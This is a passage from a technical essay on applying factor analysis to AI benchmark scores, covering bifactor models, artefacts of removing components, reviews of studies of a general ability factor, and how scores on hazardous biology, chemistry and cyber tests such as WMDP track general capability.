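loading on the general factor = λγ

loading on the cyber group factor = λ√(1 − γ²)

If cyber and biology depend equally on general ability, their correlation of 0.75 equals γ², where γ is each domain's loading on general ability, so γ is 0.87. Each test loads 0.9 × 0.87 = 0.78 on the general factor and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 on the group factor for its domain.

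One table of correlations therefore supports all of these descriptions:

| Solution | Loadings of a cyber test | Loadings of a biology test | Correlation between factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrotated | 0.84 common, +0.32 contrast | 0.84 common, −0.32 contrast | 0 |
| Varimax | 0.82 cyber, 0.37 biology | 0.37 cyber, 0.82 biology | 0 |
| Oblique | 0.90 cyber, 0 biology | 0 cyber, 0.90 biology | 0.75 |
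| Schmid–Leiman | 0.78 general, 0.45 cyber | 0.78 general, 0.45 biology | 0 |

"The cyber factor" means different things in different rows. In the oblique solution, it includes everything that makes a model good at cyber tests, including general ability, whereas after the Schmid–Leiman transformation it includes only the part that general ability doesn't explain. Two researchers could therefore describe the same data correctly, one saying that cyber skill correlates at 0.87 with general ability and the other that the cyber factor is unrelated to it.

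Under the Schmid–Leiman formulas, the ratio of general loading to group loading is the same for every cyber test, here 1.73, because the tests all have the same γ. *On the Relationship between the Higher-Order Factor Model and the Hierarchical Factor Model* (Yung, Thissen and McLeod, 1999) showed formally that the transformation imposes constraints of this kind. Real tests may well violate them, since a multiple-choice security quiz could depend mainly on general ability and breaking into a live system mainly on cyber skill.

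A bifactor model, which Holzinger and Swineford proposed in 1937, removes the constraint. Each test loads on the general factor and on one group factor, and the analyst estimates the two loadings separately. The general factor must be uncorrelated with the group factors. *Exact Exploratory Bi-factor Analysis* (Qiao, Chen and Ying, 2024) explains that without this requirement, the factors can be rotated again. An analyst could then move part of general ability into the cyber factor without changing how well the model fits the data.

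### Why two domains are not enough

The Schmid–Leiman loadings in the example assume that cyber and biology depend equally on general ability, which tests from two domains can't confirm. The model would fit exactly as well if cyber were instead identical to general ability. The cyber tests would then load 0.90 on the general factor and 0 on a group factor, while the biology tests would load 0.68 on the general factor and 0.60 on a group factor.

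A third domain settles the matter. With three domains there are three correlations between skills and three γs, and

γ²(cyber) = r(cyber, biology) × r(cyber, maths) / r(biology, maths)

Suppose that cyber correlates at 0.75 with biology and 0.80 with maths. If maths also correlates at 0.80 with biology, γ² for cyber is 0.75 × 0.80 / 0.80 = 0.75, so a quarter of the variance in cyber skill is separate from general ability. If maths instead correlates at 0.60 with biology, γ² is 0.75 × 0.80 / 0.60 = 1, and cyber has no separate part. In this example, whether cyber is a separate skill depends on how strongly maths correlates with biology.

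Bifactor models need even more tests because they have more loadings to estimate. Qiao, Chen and Ying (2025) show in *Exploratory Hierarchical Factor Analysis with an Application to Psychological Measurement* that a general factor with two or more group factors under it requires at least seven tests, one more than the example has. They also note that a factor with a single factor beneath it can be rotated freely into that factor. So a battery of only cyber tests can't separate cyber skill from general ability, however many tests it contains.

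According to the 2024 paper, the loadings are determined, apart from unusual cases, if every group has at least three tests and at least three groups have group loadings that are not in a constant ratio to their general loadings. The Schmid–Leiman pattern has that constant ratio, so if the true structure is second-order, it may be hard to separate a bifactor model's factors even with a large battery.

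The analyst may also not know which tests belong together. One traditional method is to run an oblique rotation and then the Schmid–Leiman transformation. Qiao and colleagues call this method flawed because the constant ratio it imposes is unnecessary and can lead to the wrong groups. Their alternative for bifactor models searches for the loadings and the groups at the same time. It requires the product of each test's loadings on any two group factors to be zero, so each test can belong to at most one group.

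### How much of a score is general

Researchers summarise a bifactor solution with two indices. Explained common variance (ECV) is the general factor's share of the variance that all the factors explain:

ECV = Σλ²(general) / (Σλ²(general) + Σλ²(group))

In the Schmid–Leiman solution this is 0.6075 / (0.6075 + 0.2025) = 0.75.

Omega hierarchical (ω_h) describes the total score instead. It is the share of variance in the sum of all the tests that comes from the general factor:

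ω_h = (sum of the general loadings)² / variance of the total score

Six loadings of 0.78 add up to 4.68, whose square is 21.9. The variance of the total score is 26.7, the sum of all 36 entries in the correlation table, so ω_h is 21.9 / 26.7 = 0.82. ω_h is higher than ECV because general ability raises all six scores together, while each group factor raises only three.

A high value of either index doesn't rule out a separate dangerous skill. If an analyst adds up only the three cyber tests, general ability accounts for 70% of the variance in total scores between models, the cyber group factor for 23%, and noise for 7%. Even a perfect general index would miss the 23% that comes from the cyber factor.

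Uncertainty about the loadings also makes the indices uncertain. Under the alternative solution, in which cyber is identical to general ability, ω_h is 0.84 and ECV is 0.78, hardly different from before, but the cyber group factor's share of the cyber score falls from 23% to zero. For a question about cyber, that share is therefore more useful than an index for the whole battery, though it is only as trustworthy as the method that produced the loadings.

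### Why bifactor models fit so well

A bifactor model often fits better than its rivals simply because it is more flexible. Nine tests in three domains have 36 correlations between them. To reproduce these, a single-factor model has nine loadings, a second-order model has twelve, and a bifactor model has eighteen. Every second-order model is also a special case of a bifactor model, so a bifactor model can always fit the correlations at least as closely.

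The bifactor model's extra loadings can absorb effects that aren't skills. Suppose the nine tests follow a second-order model with the cyber loadings from the example, but two of the cyber tests run on the same server, which some models handle badly. This raises the correlation between those two tests by 0.05. The second-order model can no longer fit exactly, because the change breaks the constant ratio. The bifactor model still fits perfectly if the group loadings move from 0.45 each to 0.50, 0.50 and 0.40. Its "cyber skill" factor then includes the effect of the server problem, which can't be detected from the model's fit.

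This matters for real AI scores, as Hardy and colleagues found when they compared six structures. A bifactor model whose group factors could also correlate with one another had the best RMSEA but predicted held-back answers poorly. The ordinary bifactor model predicted them far better, ranking a correct answer above a wrong one 95% of the time, and the simpler second-order model did almost as well, at 94%. The flexible structures could still fit well when they assigned questions to benchmarks at random, so a good fit alone is weak evidence that a group factor represents a real skill.

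Held-back answers and shuffled labels both help guard against false group factors. So does penalising each extra loading when comparing factor models, as the Bayesian information criterion does. Qiao and colleagues use this criterion to choose the number of group factors. Researchers can also look for pairs of questions whose relationship a structure fails to explain. Hardy and colleagues found pairs that remained related under every structure they tried, which suggests that AI models share response patterns unconnected to the skills the questions are labelled as testing.

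None of these remedies can show that a cyber factor measures cyber skill. A factor caused by a server problem would remain after most of them if the problem also affected the held-back questions. It would be stronger evidence if the factor predicted scores on a new cyber test, with different software and a different format, better than general ability alone does.

### Removing general ability without creating an artefact

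Many studies want to know what remains after accounting for general ability. The correct calculation holds the true general factor fixed. In the example, general ability explains 0.6075 of each test's variance and contributes 0.6075 to each correlation. Two cyber tests therefore have a remaining correlation of

(0.81 − 0.6075) / (1 − 0.6075) = 0.52

while a cyber test and a biology test have (0.6075 − 0.6075) / (1 − 0.6075) = 0. This is the pattern of a separate skill, positive within a domain and absent between domains.

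A tempting shortcut is to subtract the first principal component, but the component is a sum of the very scores under study. If its weights are equal, the amounts left over for each AI model must add up to zero across the tests. A model that is above expectation on one test has to be below it on others. Let v be the average variance of these leftovers and c the average covariance between two of them. With K tests, the variance of their sum is

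Kv + K(K − 1)c = 0

so c / v = −1 / (K − 1). If the leftovers have similar variances, their correlations must average about −0.20 with six tests and −0.25 with five, even when the data contain one general factor and nothing else.

In the six-test example, the shortcut gives 0.27 and −0.51 instead of the correct values, 0.52 and 0. These wrong values make cyber and biology seem to trade off against each other, although the example contains no such trade-off.

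In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute removed the first component from scores on five benchmarks. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. The benchmarks had almost equal weights on that component, between 0.44 and 0.46, and removing such a component forces the average correlation to about −0.25. The negative average is therefore no evidence of specialised abilities beneath the general one, although Krakauer interpreted the mostly negative pattern that way.

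The differences between pairs are more informative. In Krakauer's data, the remaining correlation was +0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond, which test mathematics and science, and +0.53 between GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and the programming benchmark HumanEval. Krakauer also ran an analysis that avoids the artefact by subtracting only the trend in scores over time. All ten correlations were then positive, and the same two pairs had the highest, at 0.86 and 0.90. The grouping is tentative because there were only 19 models, but it appears in both analyses.

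The artefact shrinks as the battery grows, to an average of about −0.03 with 40 tests. A safer approach is to fit a bifactor model, or to measure general ability with tests from other domains. The second method has an error in the opposite direction, because no index measures general ability perfectly and some of it remains in every score after the adjustment. If the squared correlation between the index and true general ability is 0.9, a cyber test and a biology test in the example would still correlate at 0.13 instead of 0, and two cyber tests at 0.58 instead of 0.52. A small positive correlation between dangerous domains after such an adjustment could therefore be just leftover general ability.

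### What a general factor might be

Even a correct general factor only summarizes correlations. Spearman thought it reflected one shared cause, which he compared to mental energy. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) similarly suggests that AI models may share an underlying efficiency in processing information. In the example, a single cause with loadings of 0.78, plus a separate cause for each domain, produces the observed correlations.

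In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out that a general factor can appear without any general ability. He supposed that the mind contains many small, independent elements and that each test draws on a sample of them. Tests then correlate because their samples overlap. For an AI model, the elements might be individual facts and procedures it learned in training.

Thomson's account can reproduce the six-test example exactly. Suppose there are 10,000 equally important elements. Cyber draws on a random 7,500 of them and biology on another random 7,500, and each test uses a random 81% of its domain's elements, or 6,075. The correlation between two tests is the fraction of their elements that they share. This is 0.81 for two cyber tests and about 0.61 for a cyber test and a biology test, as in the example. Every test loads 0.78 on a general factor, even though no particular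 thing inside the models corresponds to that factor.

In 2006 the Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, called mutualism. Separate abilities help each other to grow, as when better reading helps a child to learn mathematics and mathematics then helps with other subjects. Each ability has its own limit, and the limits can be completely unrelated. Once growth has finished, a version with two skills is

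cyber = c₁ + m × biology

biology = c₂ + m × cyber

where c₁ and c₂ are the unrelated limits and m is the strength of the help. If the limits vary equally between models, the skills correlate at 2m / (1 + m²). With m = 0.45 this is 0.75, so mutualism also reproduces the example exactly.

Factor analysis can't distinguish between these accounts because it uses only the correlations, which are identical in all three. Better rotation or more models wouldn't help. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* points out, a general factor among AI models could come from a shared mechanism, such as the same architecture and training objective, or from overlapping training data and later models being better.

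The accounts do predict different results when someone changes a model, for example by trying to remove cyber skill. If there is one shared cause plus a cyber-specific part, removing the specific part leaves biology skill unchanged. On Thomson's account, cyber uses 7,500 elements, and biology shares all but 1,875 of them. Deleting only those 1,875 would spare biology, but deleting all 7,500 would remove three-quarters of the elements biology uses. Under mutualism, anything that lowers cyber skill also lowers biology skill, by 0.45 units for every unit cyber loses, once the skills have settled at their new levels.

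## What factor analyses of general benchmarks have found

Since 2023, researchers have run factor analyses on AI models' scores, mostly on tests of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and programming. In every study, models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Estimates of how much of the variance in scores the largest factor explains range from a third to more than nine-tenths.

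### The first two studies

Burnell and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a collection of language tests that researchers at Stanford University ran on many companies' models. All 29 models were released by January 2023. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The researchers chose three factors using the Hull method, which identifies the point at which adding another factor stops improving the fit by much. After an oblimin rotation, the factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance respectively.

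The language-modelling tests measured how well a model predicts text, much as perplexity does. This skill had a correlation of only 0.22 with reasoning. Models with instruction tuning, a later stage of training that teaches them to follow requests, tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at predicting text (−0.50). This supports Mowshowitz's objection that perplexity doesn't measure what later training adds, at least for models of that period.

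The case for exactly three factors is weaker. The three-factor model fit the data poorly, with a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26, both far outside the usual cut-offs. The analysis estimated 81 loadings from 29 language models, many of which were different sizes or versions of the same model, such as GPT-3. The 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.22 ran from −0.14 to 0.53. Burnell and colleagues repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method, which works better with small samples, and got three similar groups of tasks, but a few tasks changed groups. For example, Dyck, a test of matching brackets, moved from the language-modelling factor to comprehension.

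Ilić and Gignac had far more data. In March 2024 they downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. They used 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics, nine of them made from questions in MMLU. The average correlation between scores on different tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 typically found in people.

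Ilić and Gignac expected the structure psychologists find in people, with several broad abilities beneath a general one. They specified four broad abilities in advance, but the fitted model gave two of them negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis then suggested one factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly. So did a two-factor model, whose factors correlated at 0.78. They settled on a bifactor model with a general factor and one group factor, which covered knowledge and reading. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, and omega hierarchical was 0.94, meaning that nearly all the variance in models' total scores came from the general factor.

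These figures are probably somewhat high. All 12 tests used text, and the three knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they practically measured the same thing. Ilić and Gignac also chose the bifactor structure after looking at the data, and it fitted acceptably only after they let the unexplained variation in three pairs of tests correlate. The general factor still seems reliable, because they got very similar results from two larger samples, of 1,599 and 2,415 models, from which they had removed fewer duplicates.

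### "Claudiness"

Newer and more capable models show much the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* covers 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks, with scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Parallel analysis supported one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor.

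The same paper gives a reason not to extend this result to all possible tests. In it, ten models took three tests that the researchers had adapted from neuropsychology. The models' average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks. But one of the three tests, a set of picture puzzles in which the model finds the missing piece of a pattern, correlated with the benchmark average at just 0.09. With only ten models, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.7, so this is only weak evidence that unusual tests depend less on the general factor.

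In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for a second dimension in the scores used to compute the ECI. It used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first principal component explained about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, with the largest ranging from 0.19 to 0.30.

The second component was borderline significant in a parallel analysis. It had positive weights on tests in which a model acts as an agent, such as doing office work in a simulated company (0.42) or operating a computer (0.35 to 0.37). It had negative weights on two vision tests (−0.35 and −0.28) and on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems (−0.26). A colleague of the analyst recognised the pattern as characteristic of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five models that scored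 highest on the component were all versions of Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

Principal components are at right angles to each other, so when the first has only positive weights, every later one must have some negative weights. The minus signs therefore don't show that Anthropic gave up mathematical skill to get better agents. The ordering of the models is better evidence, because the calculation did not include which company made each model, yet two companies ended up at opposite ends.

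Ordinary parallel analysis is strict about a second factor when the first is strong, so the component's borderline result may be stronger evidence than it seems. But Epoch AI filled in many missing scores by averaging those of the five most similar models. If the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, this would copy the family's scoring pattern into the gaps and could make the component larger. The finding fits the ECI's errors for Anthropic's models and the company's known focus on programming agents.

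A simpler check is whether tests of the same kind correlate more than tests of different kinds. Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and calculated rank correlations, which compare only the order of the models. The median correlation was 0.73 over all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI reverses the last two figures in one place in its write-up, but only the order given here fits its statement that correlations are "nearly as high" across categories as within them.

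The gap of 0.11 is consistent with models having strong general ability and a modest domain-specific component. It isn't firm evidence of this, because some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common. With five models, a measured correlation of 0.73 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to nearly 1.

### Allowing for release date and model size

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* estimates how much of the general factor reflects progress from older models to newer ones. On five benchmarks and 19 models, the first component explained 90% of the variance. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. Release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark.

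After the correction for release date, the first component still explained 77% of the variance, and the average correlation between tests had fallen only from 0.82 to 0.71. So the general factor in these data is mostly not an effect of release date. But the correction doesn't remove other differences between models, such as size. Companies often release a small, cheap model alongside a large one, and the small one will score below the trend for its release date on every test.

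Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened since the arrival of reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which work through a long series of steps before they answer. He divided the models in his study into four periods and analysed four benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval) in each.

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
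| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The samples are too small to support a trend. For the last period, Krakauer reports a second eigenvalue of 1.88 and takes it as a sign of a second dimension. That value can't be right on the usual scale, where the eigenvalues for four tests add up to 4, because the first accounts for 64% of the total and leaves only 1.44 for the rest. The cause is probably a scaling error. If software standardises scores with one variance formula and calculates eigenvalues with another, every eigenvalue is too large by a factor of n / (n − 1), where n is the number of models. Dividing Krakauer's values for the two middle periods by this factor gives the ones in his appendix, and dividing 1.88 gives 1.41. Even 1.41 is little evidence of a second dimension, because four models can produce at most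 three eigenvalues above zero, and those three average at least 1.33 even if the scores are random.

Slightly more data support the drop from the second period to the third. When the science benchmark GPQA Diamond is included, the first component's share falls from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. Krakauer interprets this as companies beginning to specialise. But the average score also rose from 59% to 80%, so the tests becoming too easy could also explain the drop.

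Krakauer's other evidence for a second dimension is no stronger. When DeepSeek V3 entered the sample, the first component turned by 6.4 degrees, which he describes as a change in what general intelligence means. But two sets of weights at that angle have a congruence coefficient of 0.99, so they count as the same factor. After he removed the first component, the remaining correlations averaged −0.24, but the removal itself produces that average. Parallel analysis did not support a second component in any of the seven samples he could test.

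Size is the other obvious suspect. Kearns suspected that the general factor in earlier studies was only a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. His structured capabilities model adds a second equation to the ordinary factor model:

f = w × ln(n) + u

Here n is the model's size in parameters, w measures how strongly each capability depends on size, and u is the part of each capability that size does not predict. Size therefore affects test scores only through the capabilities, f.

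Kearns fitted the structured capabilities model to the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The scores came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on Hugging Face. The multiple-choice tasks include detecting sarcasm, working out dates and following objects as people swap them. One factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance in the raw scores, but the structured capabilities model had three large factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was illusory.

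His own results suggest a different cause. Transforming the scores had already broken up the dominant factor before he included size, and the three shares barely changed when he did. The three new factors were also not independent of size, which explained between 38% and 55% of the variance in each, compared with 47% in the original dominant factor. Size still belongs in the model, since adding it improved the Bayesian information criterion from 222,703 to 219,439, though the RMSEA got slightly worse.

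Kearns also ran a better test of whether size explains the general factor. He predicted each task score from size alone, subtracted the prediction, and correlated what was left. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, out of a possible 19. So size, like release date, accounts for a good part of the general factor but leaves most of it unexplained.

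The three factors may also partly reflect task difficulty. The first rises in fairly small models and loads on simple tasks such as counting objects. The second appears in larger models and covers tasks about sarcasm and everyday causes. The third is mostly present in the largest models and covers tasks with many steps. Kearns interprets the factors as three capabilities, but a single ability could produce a similar pattern. Small models would all be close to guessing on the hardest tasks, so their scores on those tasks would hardly correlate with anything.

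### Six structures on one leaderboard

Hardy and colleagues compared six structures using individual answers from more than 4,000 models on all six benchmarks of the same leaderboard. Their full results include a second measure of prediction, the average gap between a structure's prediction and the actual result, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

| Structure | RMSEA | Correct answer ranked above wrong one | Average error |
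|---|---|---|---|
| One ability per benchmark, uncorrelated | 0.09 | 95% | 0.22 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 90% | 0.23 |
| Second-order: a general ability above six benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 94% | 0.24 |
| One ability per benchmark, correlated | 0.05 | 73% | 0.35 |
| Bifactor | 0.05 | 95% | 0.21 |
| Bifactor with correlated group factors | 0.04 | 77% | 0.32 |

A structure with six uncorrelated abilities predicted held-back answers about as well as the bifactor model did. This isn't evidence against general ability, because such a structure can estimate an AI model's ability on a mathematics benchmark from its other answers on that benchmark alone. It can't explain why the benchmarks correlate with each other, so it has the worst RMSEA of the six structures.

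The bifactor model, which adds a factor for each benchmark to general ability, cut the share of wrongly ranked pairs of answers from 10% to 5%. General ability alone therefore predicted well which questions a model would get right, but results also depended on something specific to each benchmark.

A group factor that covers only one benchmark may not reflect a separate skill, because it also includes the effects of that benchmark's format and scoring rule. IFEval, for example, checks whether a model obeys precise instructions, such as a limit on the number of words. Hardy and colleagues estimated that models tuned to follow instructions scored 1.82 units higher on the IFEval factor, after allowing for general ability, size and who had submitted the model. These models scored about 1 unit lower on the factor for MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories such as murder mysteries. On a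 stability index from 0 to 1, the IFEval effect scored 0.99 and the MuSR effect only 0.47.

The IFEval result fits the idea that developers can raise one kind of performance without raising the rest. But it comes from comparing existing models, which may have differed in other ways.

Hardy and colleagues also re-ranked the models by estimated general ability. The new ranking was broadly similar to the leaderboard's, with a rank correlation of 0.86. About 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 10%, but only one stayed in the top 1%. Models often lead a ranking partly because of something other than general ability, such as a real specialism, training aimed at the benchmarks, or luck. A general index is therefore least reliable for exceptional models, which matter most when assessing dangerous skills.

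### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Three correlated factors, the largest with 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | General factor with 66%, plus one group factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 models, 44 tests | Eight factors |
| Ho and colleagues | 179 models, 38 benchmarks | One ability, accounting for about 81% of the variation on well-covered benchmarks |
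| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | One factor with 75% |
| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 tasks | Five factors, the largest with 72% (raw scores) or 41% (transformed) |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | One factor with 74.5% (raw scores) or 91.8% (transformed) |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | One component with 90%, or 77% after allowing for release date |

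Some of the disagreement is only apparent. Kearns's percentages are shares of the variance that the factors explain, while most of the others are shares of all the variance, which is a larger total. Rotation accounts for some of it too. The three rotated factors that Burnell and colleagues reported correlated with one another, at 0.43 for comprehension and language modelling, 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning, and 0.22 for language modelling and reasoning. The formula for three domains then gives

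γ²(comprehension) = 0.43 × 0.51 / 0.22 ≈ 1.00

On these figures, a general factor above the three that the study reported would be identical to comprehension, with loadings of 0.43 for language modelling and 0.51 for reasoning. The estimate is very rough because it is based on only 29 models, but it is consistent with a general factor.

The range of models in the sample causes a deeper disagreement. Suppose that, in the six-test example, the domain skills and the chance part vary between models exactly as before, but that a researcher chooses models whose general ability is more alike, or less alike. The results change a great deal:

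| Spread of general ability | First component's share | Second eigenvalue | Cyber factor's share of a cyber test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as wide | 52% | 1.46 | 37% |
| As in the example | 74% | 0.80 | 20% |
| Twice as wide | 91% | 0.28 | 7% |

Two researchers could measure the same cyber skill correctly and reach different conclusions. One who studied only this year's leading models might get the results in the first row, keep two factors and report a clear cyber skill, while one who included six years of models might get those in the last row and call the skill negligible.

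Benchmarks differ widely in the range of models they cover. Epoch AI points out that one of the benchmarks it uses, METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete, has scores for models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can more easily differ from those of other tests.

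Altered copies of the same models also affect results from public leaderboards. The Open LLM Leaderboard had 4,576 entries but only 64 architectures, the basic designs that models are built on. Hardy and colleagues found that an entry's submitter explained about 9% of the variance in scores and its architecture about 4%. Ilić and Gignac got similar results after removing very different numbers of copies, so the copies seem to matter little for the general factor.

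Short tests give noisy scores, so, like very easy tests, they can appear to measure separate skills. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the average correlation was 0.73 for all 12 tests but 0.63 for the six with 52 questions or fewer.

Researchers also handle missing scores in different ways. Burnell and colleagues dropped tasks with many gaps, Epoch AI filled in the gaps, and Krakauer, whose table was only 42% full, used the few models with complete results. Correlating each pair of tests across the models with scores on both keeps more data but can produce odd values. When Krakauer did this, HumanEval and MMLU-Pro correlated at 0.04, while pairs with better coverage averaged 0.82.

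Despite these caveats, the evidence still supports a strong general factor across general benchmarks, which neither release date nor model size fully explains. The number and size of any further factors remain uncertain because they depend heavily on which models and tests a researcher includes.

### Rating what tasks demand

Factors describe how a particular population of models differs, so they can change when developers release new kinds of model, even if the tests and the older models stay the same. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, regard this dependence as a reason to look for another method. José Hernández-Orallo, a co-author of the paper, had also worked on the study of 29 models.

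Their alternative starts from the tasks. They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing increasing levels of one demand, such as logical reasoning, attention, or knowledge of the natural sciences. A language model uses the rubrics to rate each question on all 18 scales, where 0 means the question doesn't make that demand. The researchers then look at how an AI model's success rate falls as a demand rises. The model's ability on that scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

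An ability score of 3 on such a scale means the same thing regardless of which other models are tested. The researchers applied the method to 15 language models and 63 tasks. The ratings predicted which questions a model would answer correctly, including questions from benchmarks not used to build the predictor.

This suggests a test for dangerous skills that doesn't need many models. A researcher could measure a model's abilities on harmless tasks, rate the demands of a set of hacking tasks, and predict how many of them the model will solve. If the predictions were accurate for every model, the abilities measured on harmless tasks would be enough to explain hacking performance. A model that consistently solved more hacking tasks than predicted would have some ability specific to hacking.

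The method has its own weaknesses. The scales depend on people's judgement about which demands matter, and a language model judges the level of each demand in each question. The existing rubrics cover broad demands, with none for exploiting software or handling pathogens. Demands also tend to rise together. A question that needs advanced knowledge often needs careful reasoning too, so it can be hard to tell which demand caused a failure. The ratings alone can't show whether abilities correlate across models, so forecasting one skill from another still requires studying a population of models.

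### The tests these studies left out

Few of these batteries test a dangerous capability. Burnell and colleagues included tests of toxic language and social bias, but none of hacking or work with pathogens. Kearns used only BIG-Bench Hard and names safety tests as a subject for future work. The six benchmarks in Hardy and colleagues' study include GPQA, which tests advanced biology, chemistry and physics but not hazardous knowledge specifically. The benchmarks with the largest weights in Epoch AI's component analysis cover science, mathematics, programming and computer use, but not cyberattacks.

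The Open LLM Leaderboard, which supplied the data for two of the largest studies, was also out of date by the time those studies appeared. Its organisers stopped taking entries in March 2025 because its benchmarks did not test models as agents. An AI model that breaks into a computer system has to work as an agent, trying one step after another and reacting to the results, so an analysis of multiple-choice answers may have little bearing on that skill.

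Ilić and Gignac came closest to including a cyber test, because they used MMLU's computer security questions. But they combined these with questions on marketing, global facts and miscellaneous knowledge into a single score, so their analysis could not have shown whether any model was unusually good at security.

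## Biology and chemistry tests compared with general ability

Scores on tests of hazardous biology and chemistry closely follow general ability. Most of the studies contain too few biology tests to show whether any separate skill remains after allowing for general ability.

### What the tests measure

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It is called a proxy because its questions cover knowledge close to weapons work rather than instructions for it. Each question has four answer choices, so random guessing scores about 25%. Researchers also use WMDP to check whether training has removed this knowledge from a model.

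The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well models troubleshoot virology experiments. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, developed it and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers practical work with the pathogens that most concern biosecurity experts. SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory work with no particular link to danger.

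In these three tests, a model sees a list of statements and must select all the correct ones and no others. A list of five statements allows 31 selections, so a random guess is right about 3% of the time.

ProtocolQA, part of the LAB-Bench collection of biology research tasks, tests whether a model can correct errors in laboratory protocols. Its designers created the errors by changing or omitting steps in published protocols. The test is small, with 82 questions in the version that the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes. In *FUSE*, a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 66 ProtocolQA questions by the similarity of their wording and found only 28 distinct groups, the largest with 12 questions. A model that misunderstands one protocol may therefore get several questions wrong, which makes the scores noisier than they would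 be with the same number of unrelated questions.

Recent models score well above human experts on several of these tests:

| Test | Human experts | Recent AI models |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 60.5% | 87.5% (best score) |
| WMDP chemistry | 43.3% | 80.9% (best score) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Median below 33% | 43% to 59% (13 open models) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% | 61% (best of 13 open models) |

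The figures for the last two tests come from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares the company's Beam model with 12 others that anyone can download. WMDP biology is the closest to saturation, the point at which a test no longer distinguishes the strongest models. Models could still score much higher on the two SecureBio tests in the table.

Code World Model, a model built for programming, scored roughly as well as human experts on the virology and human-pathogen tests. Its scores matched or fell below those of other open models. So a model can reach expert-level scores on questions about handling viruses even if its developers didn't aim for that, as we would expect if such scores mostly follow general ability.

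A shared answer format can also create the appearance of a biology skill. The software for the three SecureBio tests uses a dollar-sign placeholder to show models where to put their answer. Some models copied the dollar sign into their answers, and the scoring program treated those answers as missing. Reflection AI corrected for this. Without the correction, the affected models would have done badly on all three tests, and a factor analysis could have shown a group factor for biology that was caused by the copied dollar signs.

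### The "Safetywashing" correlations

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated whether tests labeled as safety tests measure anything besides general ability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting ordinary gains in ability as progress in safety.

A model's capabilities score is a weighted total of its standardised scores on 12 general benchmarks, including MMLU, tests of school arithmetic, harder mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The weights come from the first principal component of the scores, which captured 70.8% of the variance across 26 chat models. The component was calculated separately for 27 base models, which have not had the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant, and it captured 78.3% of the variance among them.

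Ren and colleagues then calculated rank correlations between the capabilities score and each safety test. They also estimated training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word, and correlated that with the safety tests. Compute figures were available for 21 of the chat models. Because the study scores every safety test so that higher means safer, it reports the WMDP correlations as negative numbers. With the sign reversed, so that higher means more hazardous knowledge, they are:

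| Part of WMDP | Capabilities score, chat models | Capabilities score, base models | Training compute, chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.925 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.908 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.884 | 0.857 |

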